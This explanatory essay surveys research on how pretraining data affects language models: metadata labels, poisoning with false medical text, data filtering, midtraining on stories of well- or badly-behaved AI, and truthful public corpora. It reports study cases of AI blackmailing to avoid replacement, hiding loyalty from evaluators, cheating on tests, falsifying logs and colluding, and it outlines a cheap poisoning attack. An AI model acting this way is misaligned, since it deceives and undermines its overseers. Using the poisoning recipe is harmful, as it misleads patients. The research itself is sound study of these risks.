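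The TruthfulQA column is rare evidence on whether curation affects misconceptions, and it is encouraging but weak. Filtering raised the score by 2.6 points and labelling by 3.3, but training for longer also raised it by 2.6. These differences could easily be chance, because TruthfulQA has 817 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.7 points, and Gao and colleagues trained only one model of each kind.

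After MeCo training, a user can steer the model by starting the prompt with a web address. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with 4chan's address and 60.9% with the address of Factmonster, a trivia site. Even invented addresses chosen to suit each test, such as factquizmaster.com, raised the model's average over the ten tests from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the average of a model trained without labels barely changed. Wikipedia's address also made models' output less toxic.

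Gao and colleagues got the same average score when they replaced every domain name with a random string. The labels therefore seem to help in training by showing which documents belong together, rather than by teaching the model to trust a name such as Wikipedia. The method can separate a conspiracy site from a medical journal, but the person who picks the address at the start of the prompt has to judge which one to believe.

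*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that labelling text with its web address sped up training, but labelling it with quality scores or broad topics did not. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, tested finer labels on models of 1.5 billion parameters. Quality scores rounded to whole numbers still made no difference, but scores about ten times finer worked almost as well as addresses. With either fine scores or addresses, a model reached the standard model's final level after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. After the full training, the gain in scores was small. The average over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning was 46.7% without labels, 47.3% with fine quality scores and 47.7% with addresses. Using both labels together did not help further.

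### When source labels hurt

Labels can also make a model worse at working out what kind of text it is reading. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial sentences made of symbols. Each sentence followed one of 32 grammars, which the researchers created by choosing between two sets of rules at each of five levels. Labels on half of the training sentences revealed the choice at some or all levels. The trained model then got the beginning of an unlabelled sentence and had to complete it grammatically. The table shows how often it succeeded.

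| Levels labelled in training | First 5 symbols given | First 10 given | First 25 given | First 50 given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Given only the first five symbols, the models trained with many labels failed almost completely because they could not identify which grammar applied. A model that can get this information from a label has less need to learn to infer it from the text. Given longer beginnings, these models caught up, and those trained with three levels of labels did slightly better than the model trained without labels.

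This may explain why Gao and colleagues found gains, since every prompt in their main comparison included five worked examples, which give a model plenty of context. A user who types "does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis" gives it hardly any. But the artificial grammars are far simpler than web text, and Higuchi and colleagues mixed labelled and unlabelled sentences throughout training instead of ending with a cooldown. A MeCo model might therefore not fail in the same way. Testing one on short questions about misconceptions, with and without an address, would show whether it does.

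### False medical text in the corpus

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested whether adding false text makes a model worse, as we would expect if removing it helps. They replaced some of the text in The Pile with false medical articles written by a model. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the main result, that replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each.

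TechSpot reports that at this level, more than 7% of the trained model's answers contained incorrect information. A model trained on clean text would also have got some answers wrong. The attacks also increased harmful answers on medical subjects that the false articles did not cover. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100.

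This estimate assumes that an attacker must poison the same share of a larger corpus. That is probably right here because, unlike the trigger phrase that Souly and colleagues planted, false claims about vaccines compete with a large amount of accurate text. But the relevant share is the attacker's share of the text about vaccines, which is much higher than 0.001% because only a small part of The Pile is about vaccines.

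*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the altered models did as well as before on standard benchmarks. Benchmarks are the usual evidence that data filters work, but if they don't detect added medical misinformation, they are unlikely to detect the benefit of removing it. A quality classifier might also miss articles containing such misinformation, since a model can write them in whatever style scores well.

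*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* argues that having experts read the training data would be too expensive. Alber and colleagues instead checked the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. In principle, developers could screen medical training text the same way. But harmful claims are probably rarer in a training corpus than in that test, so a larger share of the flagged passages would be false alarms.

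### Selecting text because it is true

None of the pretraining experiments above selected documents for being true. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) comes closer, but it studies fine-tuning, a much later stage of training. The researchers took human-written and model-written documents about particular subjects, removed claims they judged incorrect, and joined the remaining claims into new training texts. They then fine-tuned models on these texts and measured how often the models made things up. They argue that a model's own internal beliefs can improve its factuality. A fine-tuning set is small enough to check claim by claim, but a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens would need a reliable automatic checker that uses little compute.

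Even a perfect checker would not prevent errors about rarely mentioned facts, such as strangers' birthdays. *PretrainRL* argues that factual errors come mainly from this uneven coverage of facts in the corpus rather than from false text. The researchers therefore add reinforcement learning during pretraining to try to strengthen the true answers. Alber and colleagues' result shows that false text matters too, at least when many documents promote the same falsehoods about one subject.

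### Removing a field of knowledge

Developers can also remove text that is accurate but dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering pretraining data can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Post-training can teach a model to refuse dangerous questions, but someone who has the parameters can undo the refusals with further training. If the model never learned the dangerous subject, it has no hidden knowledge for further training to recover, so an attacker would have to find suitable text and teach the model from it.

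A filter of this kind only has to recognise a subject, which is easier than judging whether a page is true. It can miss a few pages and still work, if Gu and colleagues are right that models don't learn facts that fall below a certain frequency. Filtering may make the model less useful for legitimate work near the forbidden subject, since a page about how a pathogen spreads could help a vaccine researcher as well as an attacker. A model with a search tool could still read about the subject online. Developers can filter text on other subjects in the same way, including AI itself.

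## Adding documents that describe good conduct

Text about AI on the web includes science fiction about machines that turn on people and research papers that describe in detail how an AI might deceive its developers. A model trained on this text might learn to expect such behavior from AIs, then behave that way itself when given the role of an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. To reduce this risk, developers can filter the text out, or leave it in and add documents in which AIs behave well.

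### Pretraining on good and bad examples

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared the two remedies by pretraining models from scratch. Their test has 4,174 short scenarios, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from blog posts, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about the dangers of AI. Each scenario offers two actions, and the one developers would not want always gives the AI some advantage, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the new system loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators. A model that guessed at random would have a misalignment rate of 50%.

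Other language models wrote the training documents. For each of 2,671 scenarios, they produced about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation behaved well, and about as many in which one behaved badly. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the other action. The researchers held back the remaining 1,503 scenarios, which came from a textbook, and generated no documents for them.

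They then trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For one model, they used a list of blocked terms to remove text about AI, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. Two others got the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which came to 5.5 billion tokens, or the output of 1,375 writers like the one imagined earlier. The table shows misalignment rates before any post-training.

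| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| 1% documents on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| 1% documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI, and it also worked on scenarios that no document in the corpus matched. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had read almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations, while the good examples often showed an AI considering the harmful action and deciding against it.

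The evidence for harm is weaker. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate by 6 points on the matching scenarios, to 51%, which is about what guessing would produce. They did not raise it on the held-out scenarios. The filtering result suggests that ordinary web text about AI makes models somewhat worse, but the blocklist removed general discussion of AI along with stories about evil machines, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

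The held-out scenarios are also not fully independent. They came from different source material, but the same model wrote them, in the same two-choice format and about the same kinds of risk. The results show that the lesson carries over to new stories, but not whether it carries over to an AI doing real work. Because the added documents are synthetic and often fictional, the experiment tests the effect of describing good conduct, not the effect of truthful text.

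### What was left after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers tested them with a system prompt (instructions given before the conversation) asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The ordinary model's misalignment rate was now 34%, while the rate for the model with good examples stayed at 9%. Post-training had narrowed the gap from 36 percentage points to 25.

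The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up misbehaving less often than the ordinary model, but more often than the model trained on good examples. This resembles the experiment in which training on 4chan text made toxicity easier to remove later. The result fits poorly with the idea of self-fulfilling misalignment, at least in its simple form, which implies that more text about misbehaviour should make the finished assistant behave worse.

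Developers may not need to add these documents early in training. Tice and colleagues also added about 500 million tokens of good examples in only the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, this model had a misalignment rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on ten times as many such tokens spread throughout. A developer could therefore train an existing base model on the documents, and later revise them, without paying for another pretraining run.

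The documents made the models somewhat less capable. The average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were added throughout training, and to 47% when they were added only late. Tice and colleagues call this drop minimal, but it varied by benchmark. Adding the documents throughout lowered the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 85% to 74%. Adding them only late nearly avoided that loss but lowered the score on MMLU, an academic exam, from 53% to 47%. The team trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

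Two features of the post-training probably helped the effect survive. It included no reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. Its safety examples dealt mostly with toxic or dangerous requests from users and rarely with deception or power-seeking by the AI, so little of the post-training competed with what the documents had taught.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of the pretrained model on 230,000 of Tice's documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens). They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI, and gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three to reason, using example answers and reinforcement learning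 on mathematics, code and other problems. They left out safety training because it might have hidden the effect of the documents.

As expected, the model trained on text about good AI did best on Tice's multiple-choice scenarios, and the one trained on text about bad AI did worst. The differences among the three models were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the held-out scenarios. All three also chose the desired action much more often than Tice's models had.

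On five of seven chat tests, however, the two sets of documents led to similar scores. One of the seven used real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that tend to draw deceptive replies from models. Another gave the model a chance to blackmail somebody to avoid being replaced. The model trained on documents about good AI did better on the blackmail test, and the model trained on documents about bad AI did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On every test, both models did at least as well as the one trained on neither set.

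In the last group of tests, the models acted as agents. Some tasks were programming problems with requirements that no honest solution could meet, so any model that passed had cheated. Others tested whether the models secretly broke rules. The model trained on text about good AI did best at not falsifying logs and not colluding with other agents, but worst on a task about checking a long document. On average, the three models did not differ significantly.

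OpenAI says it has no good explanation for why documents about bad AI often helped as much as documents about good AI. One hypothesis is that both kinds make possible failures more salient to the model, so it learns good behaviour more easily from reinforcement learning. If so, the documents work more by informing the model about a subject than by giving it a character to imitate.

Tice's group replied that they accepted much of this and agreed that most of the effect seemed to come from making the relevant ideas more salient. They also pointed out that the effect on cases close to the documents had survived heavy reinforcement learning, that the documents had helped in chat, and that good examples had helped on some agent tests similar to those examples. They had made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and they expect better documents to help agents more.

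That is possible, and OpenAI also considers the question open because 340 million tokens may be too few and the effects of documents added in pretraining may last longer than those of documents added in midtraining. But the good chat results may only show that models that have read thousands of stories about AIs in moral dilemmas are better at noticing when they are being tested.

### When later training points the other way

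Developers can't give an assistant examples for every situation it will meet, so they hope midtraining documents will determine how it generalises from the examples it does get. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an invented world where AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. A clerk can either follow a charter, which shares out work by rules such as preferring the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, or maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The charter never mentions cost, and the crew it favours costs about one and a half times as much as the cheapest on average.

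The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters. The researchers midtrained it on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, mixed with ordinary text, and gave it basic training as an assistant. They then trained it on the task with 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in tests, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained on documents about profit-seeking clerks chose profit 92% of the time. Both copies learned the task from the same examples, so the documents must have caused the difference.

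The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) so that they favoured profit over the charter. With these examples, the charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse test, where 2% of the examples favoured the charter, the profit-trained model chose profit 46% of the time, down from 92%.

This is less strange than it first appears, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well and gave the model no reason to prefer either. All of the evidence in this stage that could distinguish the motives pointed to profit. Suppose a model started with odds of 90 to 10 for the charter and treated each contrary example as 1.025 times as likely under the profit motive. Its odds after 164 examples would be

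$$\frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \left(\frac{1}{1.025}\right)^{164} \approx 0.16$$

which corresponds to following the charter about 14% of the time. Training doesn't literally work by updating odds, but the sum shows that weak evidence can overturn a strong starting point if it is consistent and nothing opposes it. A real post-training dataset has millions of examples, and a developer would struggle to guarantee that none of them rewards the wrong motive.

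The change was also hard to notice by asking the model about its values. Although it now chose profit, it could describe the charter's rules as well as before and endorsed them about as often when asked.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether midtraining documents could teach rules that the later examples never demonstrated. In this experiment, the later examples all followed the seven-clause charter but required only five of its clauses, so the model could learn the other two only from the documents. The documents raised correct use of those two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed clerks applying the two clauses with documents that only described the clauses in general terms, so the worked examples accounted for a good part of the improvement.

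The result was worse in a second setting, which used an invented programming language called Python 4. In this language, every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". Midtraining documents described eight of its rules, and later training examples demonstrated four of them. During this later training, models of every size tested came to use the other four rules less.

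Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' influence too. In a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the model learned the task from examples, but by only 8 points when it learned through reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A model allowed to reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew.

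The tasks are artificial, and the researchers mostly trained one model per condition, using publicly known methods. AI companies may have better methods. Still, the study covers larger models than Tice's did, and its results make it hard to rely on midtraining to protect against mistakes in later training.

### Teaching the reasons for a rule

Midtraining looks better when later training supports it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a model on documents that discuss its spec, the text in which a developer sets out how the model should behave and why. For their first demonstration, they trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents that explained a preference for some cheeses over others, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preference to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for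 American things. Both copies then learned the cheese preferences from the same chats. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

In a more serious test of the method, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Combining spec documents with example conversations cut the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Example conversations with written reasoning, but no spec documents, cut it only to 48% and 14%, respectively. Documents alone did much less than the combination.

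But in the second Qwen model, the advantage disappeared when the researchers used very many examples with written reasoning, because both methods then brought the rate close to zero. The documents may be most useful to developers who have few good examples. The reasons given in the documents also seem to matter. Models that had read only bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy to justify harm. In the first Qwen model, this happened in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations of the values behind the rules.

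Anthropic reports a similar result on its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. It concludes that safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, and that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, probably from science fiction. In one test, the model behaved considerably worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if the safety training were tied to the name.

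Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of the character it wants Claude to have) and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were openly fictional and were not about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues report that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI found the opposite in most of its realistic tests. The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so it is unclear which difference explains the disagreement. Anthropic's documents may have given later training more to build on because they described one named assistant in detail and explained its principles, whereas Tice's described many unrelated AIs.

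Anthropic found a more efficient method than documents, which was to train on chats in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma. On a set of three tests that included blackmail, 3 million tokens of these chats worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the tests, which had lowered the misalignment rate from 22% to about 1%. The quality of the reasoning in the answers made a large difference. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate rose to 19%.

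### Early or late, and how long it lasts

The effect of such documents can fade quickly with further training. In a small study, *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant on roughly 3,000 documents that linked good AI with compassion for animals. It scored 76.8% on 26 questions about animal welfare, compared with 40.4% for a copy trained on questions and compassionate answers. After both models were trained on 2,500 unrelated assistant examples, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant.

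The comparison was not quite fair, because the first copy learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the second from only 0.19 million, but this imbalance makes the loss of the advantage more striking. Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a finished assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues started from a base model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that this difference affects how well the model retains what it learned.

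In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) argue for starting at the beginning of pretraining. They inserted short comments into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, rather than adding whole documents. Another model wrote these comments in the first person, judging the preceding text by a written constitution. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the corpus. To compare timing, the researchers trained some 3-billion-parameter models on the comments throughout pretraining and others on the same comments only at the end.

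Adding the comments early in training changed the models' values more than adding them late. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the model that saw them early chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the model that saw them late. In smaller models trained on less text, the gap was only about 4 points. Adding the comments late worked at least as well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests.

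This appears to contradict Tice's finding that documents added late in training provide most of the benefit. The two studies added different text and measured different things, and the jailbreak result suggests that the best timing depends on the behaviour. Tice's scenarios closely resemble the added documents, so recent training on those documents may be enough to answer them, while changing a model's general priorities may take longer exposure.

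The benefit of early comments on the moral dilemmas also depended on post-training, appearing only when the example answers had the same style and values as the comments. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened all the models' values, although those with early comments kept their lead. Mixing 5% of the earlier safety examples into the lessons restored most of what the models had lost. Minder and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, where OpenAI's effects mostly disappeared.

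### Does post-training settle the matter anyway?

Some writers expect later training to outweigh the corpus. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that companies will train models to be neutral on sensitive subjects such as religion, rather than leave their views to the text they happen to read, and that any opinions the models do have will be side effects of other training. For example, he says training for helpfulness pulls models towards Buddhism.

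Readers of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which advanced AI turns against its developers, have complained that such stories could come true by ending up in training data. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, responded in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written when Claude 4 was current. The post argues that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant it was trained to be, and not like the robots of science fiction. It adds that Claude even seems to share its developer's interest in animal rights, which most people who write on the web do not. The group expects reinforcement learning to further reduce the influence of web text as it takes up a growing share of computing power.

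The group cites as evidence an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained Claude on fake documents that described it as a habitual cheat on difficult tasks. Claude then cheated more, but every kind of post-training that addressed its behaviour, and not just the format of its answers, sharply reduced the cheating.

Much of the newer evidence supports this view. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning training influenced realistic behaviour more than either set of documents did. In the shipping experiment, 164 examples reversed the effect of 190 million tokens, and ordinary assistant training eliminated the advantage of the animal-welfare documents. The prediction about computing power also seems right so far, since Minder and colleagues note that some companies already use about as much for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

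But Claude 4 is a poor example for the group's case. It blackmailed people in Anthropic's tests, and Kutasov and colleagues trace this to pretraining. Tice's 25-point gap after post-training is further evidence that the corpus can still matter, although that post-training was light. Post-training therefore seems to override the documents when it contradicts them or directly addresses a behaviour. Otherwise, a model may behave as it learned to in pretraining. That leaves the corpus considerable influence, because developers can't anticipate every situation, and an agent that works alone for hours will meet many that post-training didn't demonstrate.

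Individual authors still have little reason to avoid writing about dangerous AI because, as the AI Futures Project points out, one more story makes almost no difference. Tice's team needed millions of documents about bad AI to raise the misalignment rate by 6 points. The AI Futures Project adds that if the effect is real, developers can use it by giving a model a million stories about AIs that behave well. Tice and colleagues in effect tried this with about 7.5 million documents.

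Outsiders can now use models to write on that scale. Alexander mentions a "Silverbook strategy" of publishing 5,000 related novels so as not to get lost in the corpus. Tice and colleagues later used hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AI, supplied by Aaron Silverbook's team, in some of their midtraining experiments. This route depends on a developer choosing to include the stories, which is much more reliable than waiting for a crawler to find them.

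### Documents that work whether or not they are true

Descriptions of people can change a model too. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) wrote four versions of a collection of synthetic news articles, research papers and forum threads about how people use AI assistants. The versions describe the same tasks, but each gives users a different main motive: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own legitimate goals, or just getting the task done. The researchers trained separate copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on each version.

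The copy trained on documents about exploitative users became suspicious of people in general. It attributed bad intentions to the user in 78% of harmless requests, while the other copies did so in at most 2%. In a game where players could send money to a partner in the hope of getting more back, it sent an average of $0.08 to a person who had exploited others and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. In a simulated fishing community, adding one agent based on this copy to four ordinary ones led all 15 groups tested to exhaust their fish stock. Documents from Tice's collection about badly behaved AI did not produce the same beliefs, so models seem to learn what people are like separately from what AIs are like.

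When documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the tokens in further training of a finished assistant, the model endorsed the documents' claims 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. The researchers did not follow this with full post-training, and the same 1% in a pretraining corpus might have less effect.

At most one of the four versions can be right about what mainly motivates users, but each copy came to endorse the version it was trained on. The researchers also examined the models' internal representations with a method like the one described earlier for separating true from false statements. They fitted it on the original model, using simple facts about cities and translations, and applied it to the trained copies. Each copy represented its own version's claims as more true than the others'. Training on a consistent set of documents had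 changed what the model treated as true, regardless of whether the documents were accurate.

The same problem affects documents with a worthier purpose. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a template that claimed researchers had found AI systems to be naturally compassionate, and software filled in the names of institutions at random from a list. They found that appeals to trusted institutions worked especially well. The resulting documents may make a model kinder to animals, but partly by teaching it made-up research findings.

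Developers can avoid this by using clearly fictional stories, which make no claims about the world. They can also use documents that explain why an assistant should not blackmail anyone, since readers can judge the reasons for themselves. Labelling a false claim as false is less reliable. Kumar and colleagues cite work in which models adopted claims that their training documents had labelled false.

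Some of Tice's scenarios include a temptation to deceive, so a lower misalignment rate may mean that a model is less likely to lie. The lower rate is not evidence that the model's beliefs are accurate, and neither is honesty on the MASK benchmark.

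## Building a public collection of truthful text

Models can come to treat invented documents as true, so people who want them to learn from truthful writing have to check its accuracy and then supply it in a form developers will use. Wikipedia does both. The larger open collections are a good guide to supplying text but not much help with checking it.

### What the open collections contain

Developers like Wikipedia because it is fairly reliable and its licence lets anyone copy the text, but it is small and does not accept unpublished first-hand reports.

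*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 8 terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, Stack Exchange and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) presents about 2 trillion tokens of text in many languages, much of it from governments, libraries and scientific archives. Both teams accept only text that is out of copyright or has a licence allowing reuse for any purpose.

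Licences are hard to check. Kandpal and colleagues worried about "license laundering", where somebody reposts another person's work under a licence its owner never gave. They left out OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers, because they did not trust its licence records. Langlais and colleagues, however, relied on OpenAlex for most of their scientific papers.

Both teams remove toxic text and personal information, but the right to copy a page doesn't show that the page is accurate. Patents are the Common Pile's second-largest source, and people who apply for patents have an incentive to praise their inventions. Many of the collection's books date from before 1929 because their US copyright has expired. A medical handbook from 1910 could therefore be legally included even if it recommends mercury as a treatment.

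Models trained on this text do well on academic questions. Kandpal and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat those trained on Common Corpus and two other open collections on every test. It also beat the model trained on FineWeb, a corpus of ordinary web pages, on MMLU and ARC, but the FineWeb model did better on most other tests, including HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes. Kandpal and colleagues cite work in which HellaSwag scores depended most on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile.

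Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. It beat older models of the same size and training length on more than half of the tests, though a newer model with 36 times as much training text did better on most of them. None of these tests measures whether a model repeats misconceptions. Langlais and colleagues report that their two small models performed about as well as others of their size.

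Personal writing is scarce in the Common Pile partly because of the licence check. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages marked as Creative Commons, a standard public licence. The licence may cover only a photograph on the page, so the team inspected the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those where it covered everything. Even if the woman with the views on traffic put the right notice on her blog, the Common Pile would not include it, because her site is too small. The organisers of a collection for people like her would have to ask each contributor to confirm that the text is their own and to choose a licence.

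### Who decides what is true

A panel appointed to rule on each entry would soon run into the same disagreements as everyone else. Even sorting sources is contentious. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports that state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57% of chatbot responses. Its list of top sources includes Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin sites, alongside Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency, and many people would object to treating these alike.

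It seems more workable to record what kind of claim a sentence makes and what a checker has confirmed. For the woman's writing, that might look like this:

| Kind of claim | Possible wording | What a checker can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Between 8 and 9 a.m. on 17 May 2022, 900 cars crossed the market square. | The count, from a video or a second observer |
| Fact that may go out of date | In 2022, the bypass had one lane in each direction. | The state of the road in that year |
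| Disputed claim | Shopkeepers on the square expect the closure to cost them customers, while campaigners expect it to bring more. | That each side said so |
| First-person claim | A resident with asthma says she breathes more easily on days when the square is closed to cars. | That she said so |

The date and the speaker should appear in the sentence itself because, although source labels at the top of a document can help in training, a developer's cleaning software may delete them. The Common Pile's filters remove repetitive text such as licence statements, so a standard line like "Checked by two volunteers" could disappear from every entry.

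Entries written from a template have a similar problem. The Common Pile treats two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams, which are runs of 20 units (taken here as words). If two 400-word entries differ in only one number, each has 381 runs, and at most 20 of them include that number. About 95% would therefore match, and only one entry would be kept. Volunteers would do better to write each entry from scratch, and the varied wording should also help a model learn the facts.

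### Fact-checks that teach the myth

A fact-check usually repeats the false claim it refutes, which is a problem if a model learns the claim but not the refutation. Mayne and colleagues (2026) report that models mislearn documents that contain negations.

Language models have long struggled with negation. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) cite an estimate that about a quarter of English sentences contain negation, and several studies in which models had trouble understanding such sentences. They acknowledge that the largest models may do better. Those studies tested how well models understand negated sentences when reading them, so they are only indirect evidence about what models learn from training on them.

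The training objective may explain why. In the sentence "It is a myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", training penalizes the model for failing to predict "arthritis", just as it would on a page that promotes the myth. The update makes "arthritis" more probable after "cracking your knuckles causes". A model could learn to make this increase depend on the words "It is a myth that", but it can lower its penalty without doing so.

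If that is right, an entry should state the truth directly: "People who crack their knuckles get arthritis about as often as everyone else." A page that keeps repeating the word "myth" may be poor training data even if it is excellent for a worried reader. Some pages have to repeat a rumour because people search for its exact words. These pages are probably safer in a search index than in training data, because the assistant then has the whole refutation in its prompt when it answers.

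### Where the text should enter

If 10,000 people each contributed 100 entries of 200 tokens, the collection would contain 200 million tokens. That is about 0.003% of Olmo 3's pretraining text, and a model would retain few individual facts from such a small share. In Olmo 3's midtraining mix, the same entries would make up 0.2%, or about 1.4% if the developers included them seven times. At that share, the collection is worth trying for explanations of common misconceptions, where many entries support the same answer. But a developer has to choose to use the collection, and any mistakes stay in the model until the developer trains the next one.

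Retrieval suits single reports. It also suits facts that change, because a correction takes effect as soon as the search index includes it. In 2026, Meta began applying retrieval to ordinary posts. According to Flash.gr's *Η Meta χρησιμοποιεί όλες τις δημόσιες αναρτήσεις χρηστών*, its assistant, built on a model called Muse Spark, can search public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when it answers. The woman's Facebook post, which outside crawlers can't read, could therefore affect an answer even if no model has trained on it.

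The report describes a system that also draws on recommended content and "social signals", presumably measures of popularity. If so, the assistant may draw more on posts that engagement ranking already favours. Pointing the same kind of search at a checked collection would be easy enough, but someone would first have to build one that covers what people ask about.

### From a post about a side effect to an entry

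Suppose a man writes on Facebook: "Day 4 on the new blood pressure pills and the nightmares are unreal. Three of my mates get them too. Doctors keep quiet about it." The post may help other patients, but it isn't ready for a collection of truthful text.

A volunteer would first ask the man whether he agrees to publication. Because this is health information, he should know that he can't fully take it back later. The volunteer would then ask for the details that make one person's report informative: the drug and dose, what else he was taking, when the nightmares began, and whether they stopped after his doctor changed the prescription.

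The post makes three claims, and they need different treatment. The nightmares are his own experience, so they can go in as his report. His friends' nightmares are hearsay, though the friends could contribute their own accounts. The remark about doctors is partly checkable, because the leaflet in the box either lists nightmares or does not. The finished entry might read:

> In spring 2026, a man in his fifties reported nightmares that began four days after he started taking drug X, 40 mg a day, for high blood pressure. They ended within a week of his doctor switching him to another drug. He was also taking a sleeping pill. The cause of the nightmares is unknown.

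The season and the age band make him harder to identify. Mentioning the sleeping pill gives readers another possible explanation. The last sentence omits "this does not prove that drug X causes nightmares" because that wording would put the unproven claim word for word into the training text.

Even a truthful set of these entries could mislead a model. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1% of adults start having nightmares in any given month, whatever medication they take. If 100,000 people start the drug, about 1,000 of them will start having nightmares within a month by coincidence. Only those 1,000 have something to post about, so the collection could end up with 1,000 honest accounts that mention the drug and nightmares together. A model that learns from frequencies may well infer that the drug causes nightmares.

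The collection needs another entry that compares how often people had nightmares on the drug and on a placebo, because checking each account more carefully won't fix this problem. An assistant should read that entry along with the man's. This is a good reason to keep individual medical accounts for retrieval and to give trial results priority in training.

### Propaganda by the same routes

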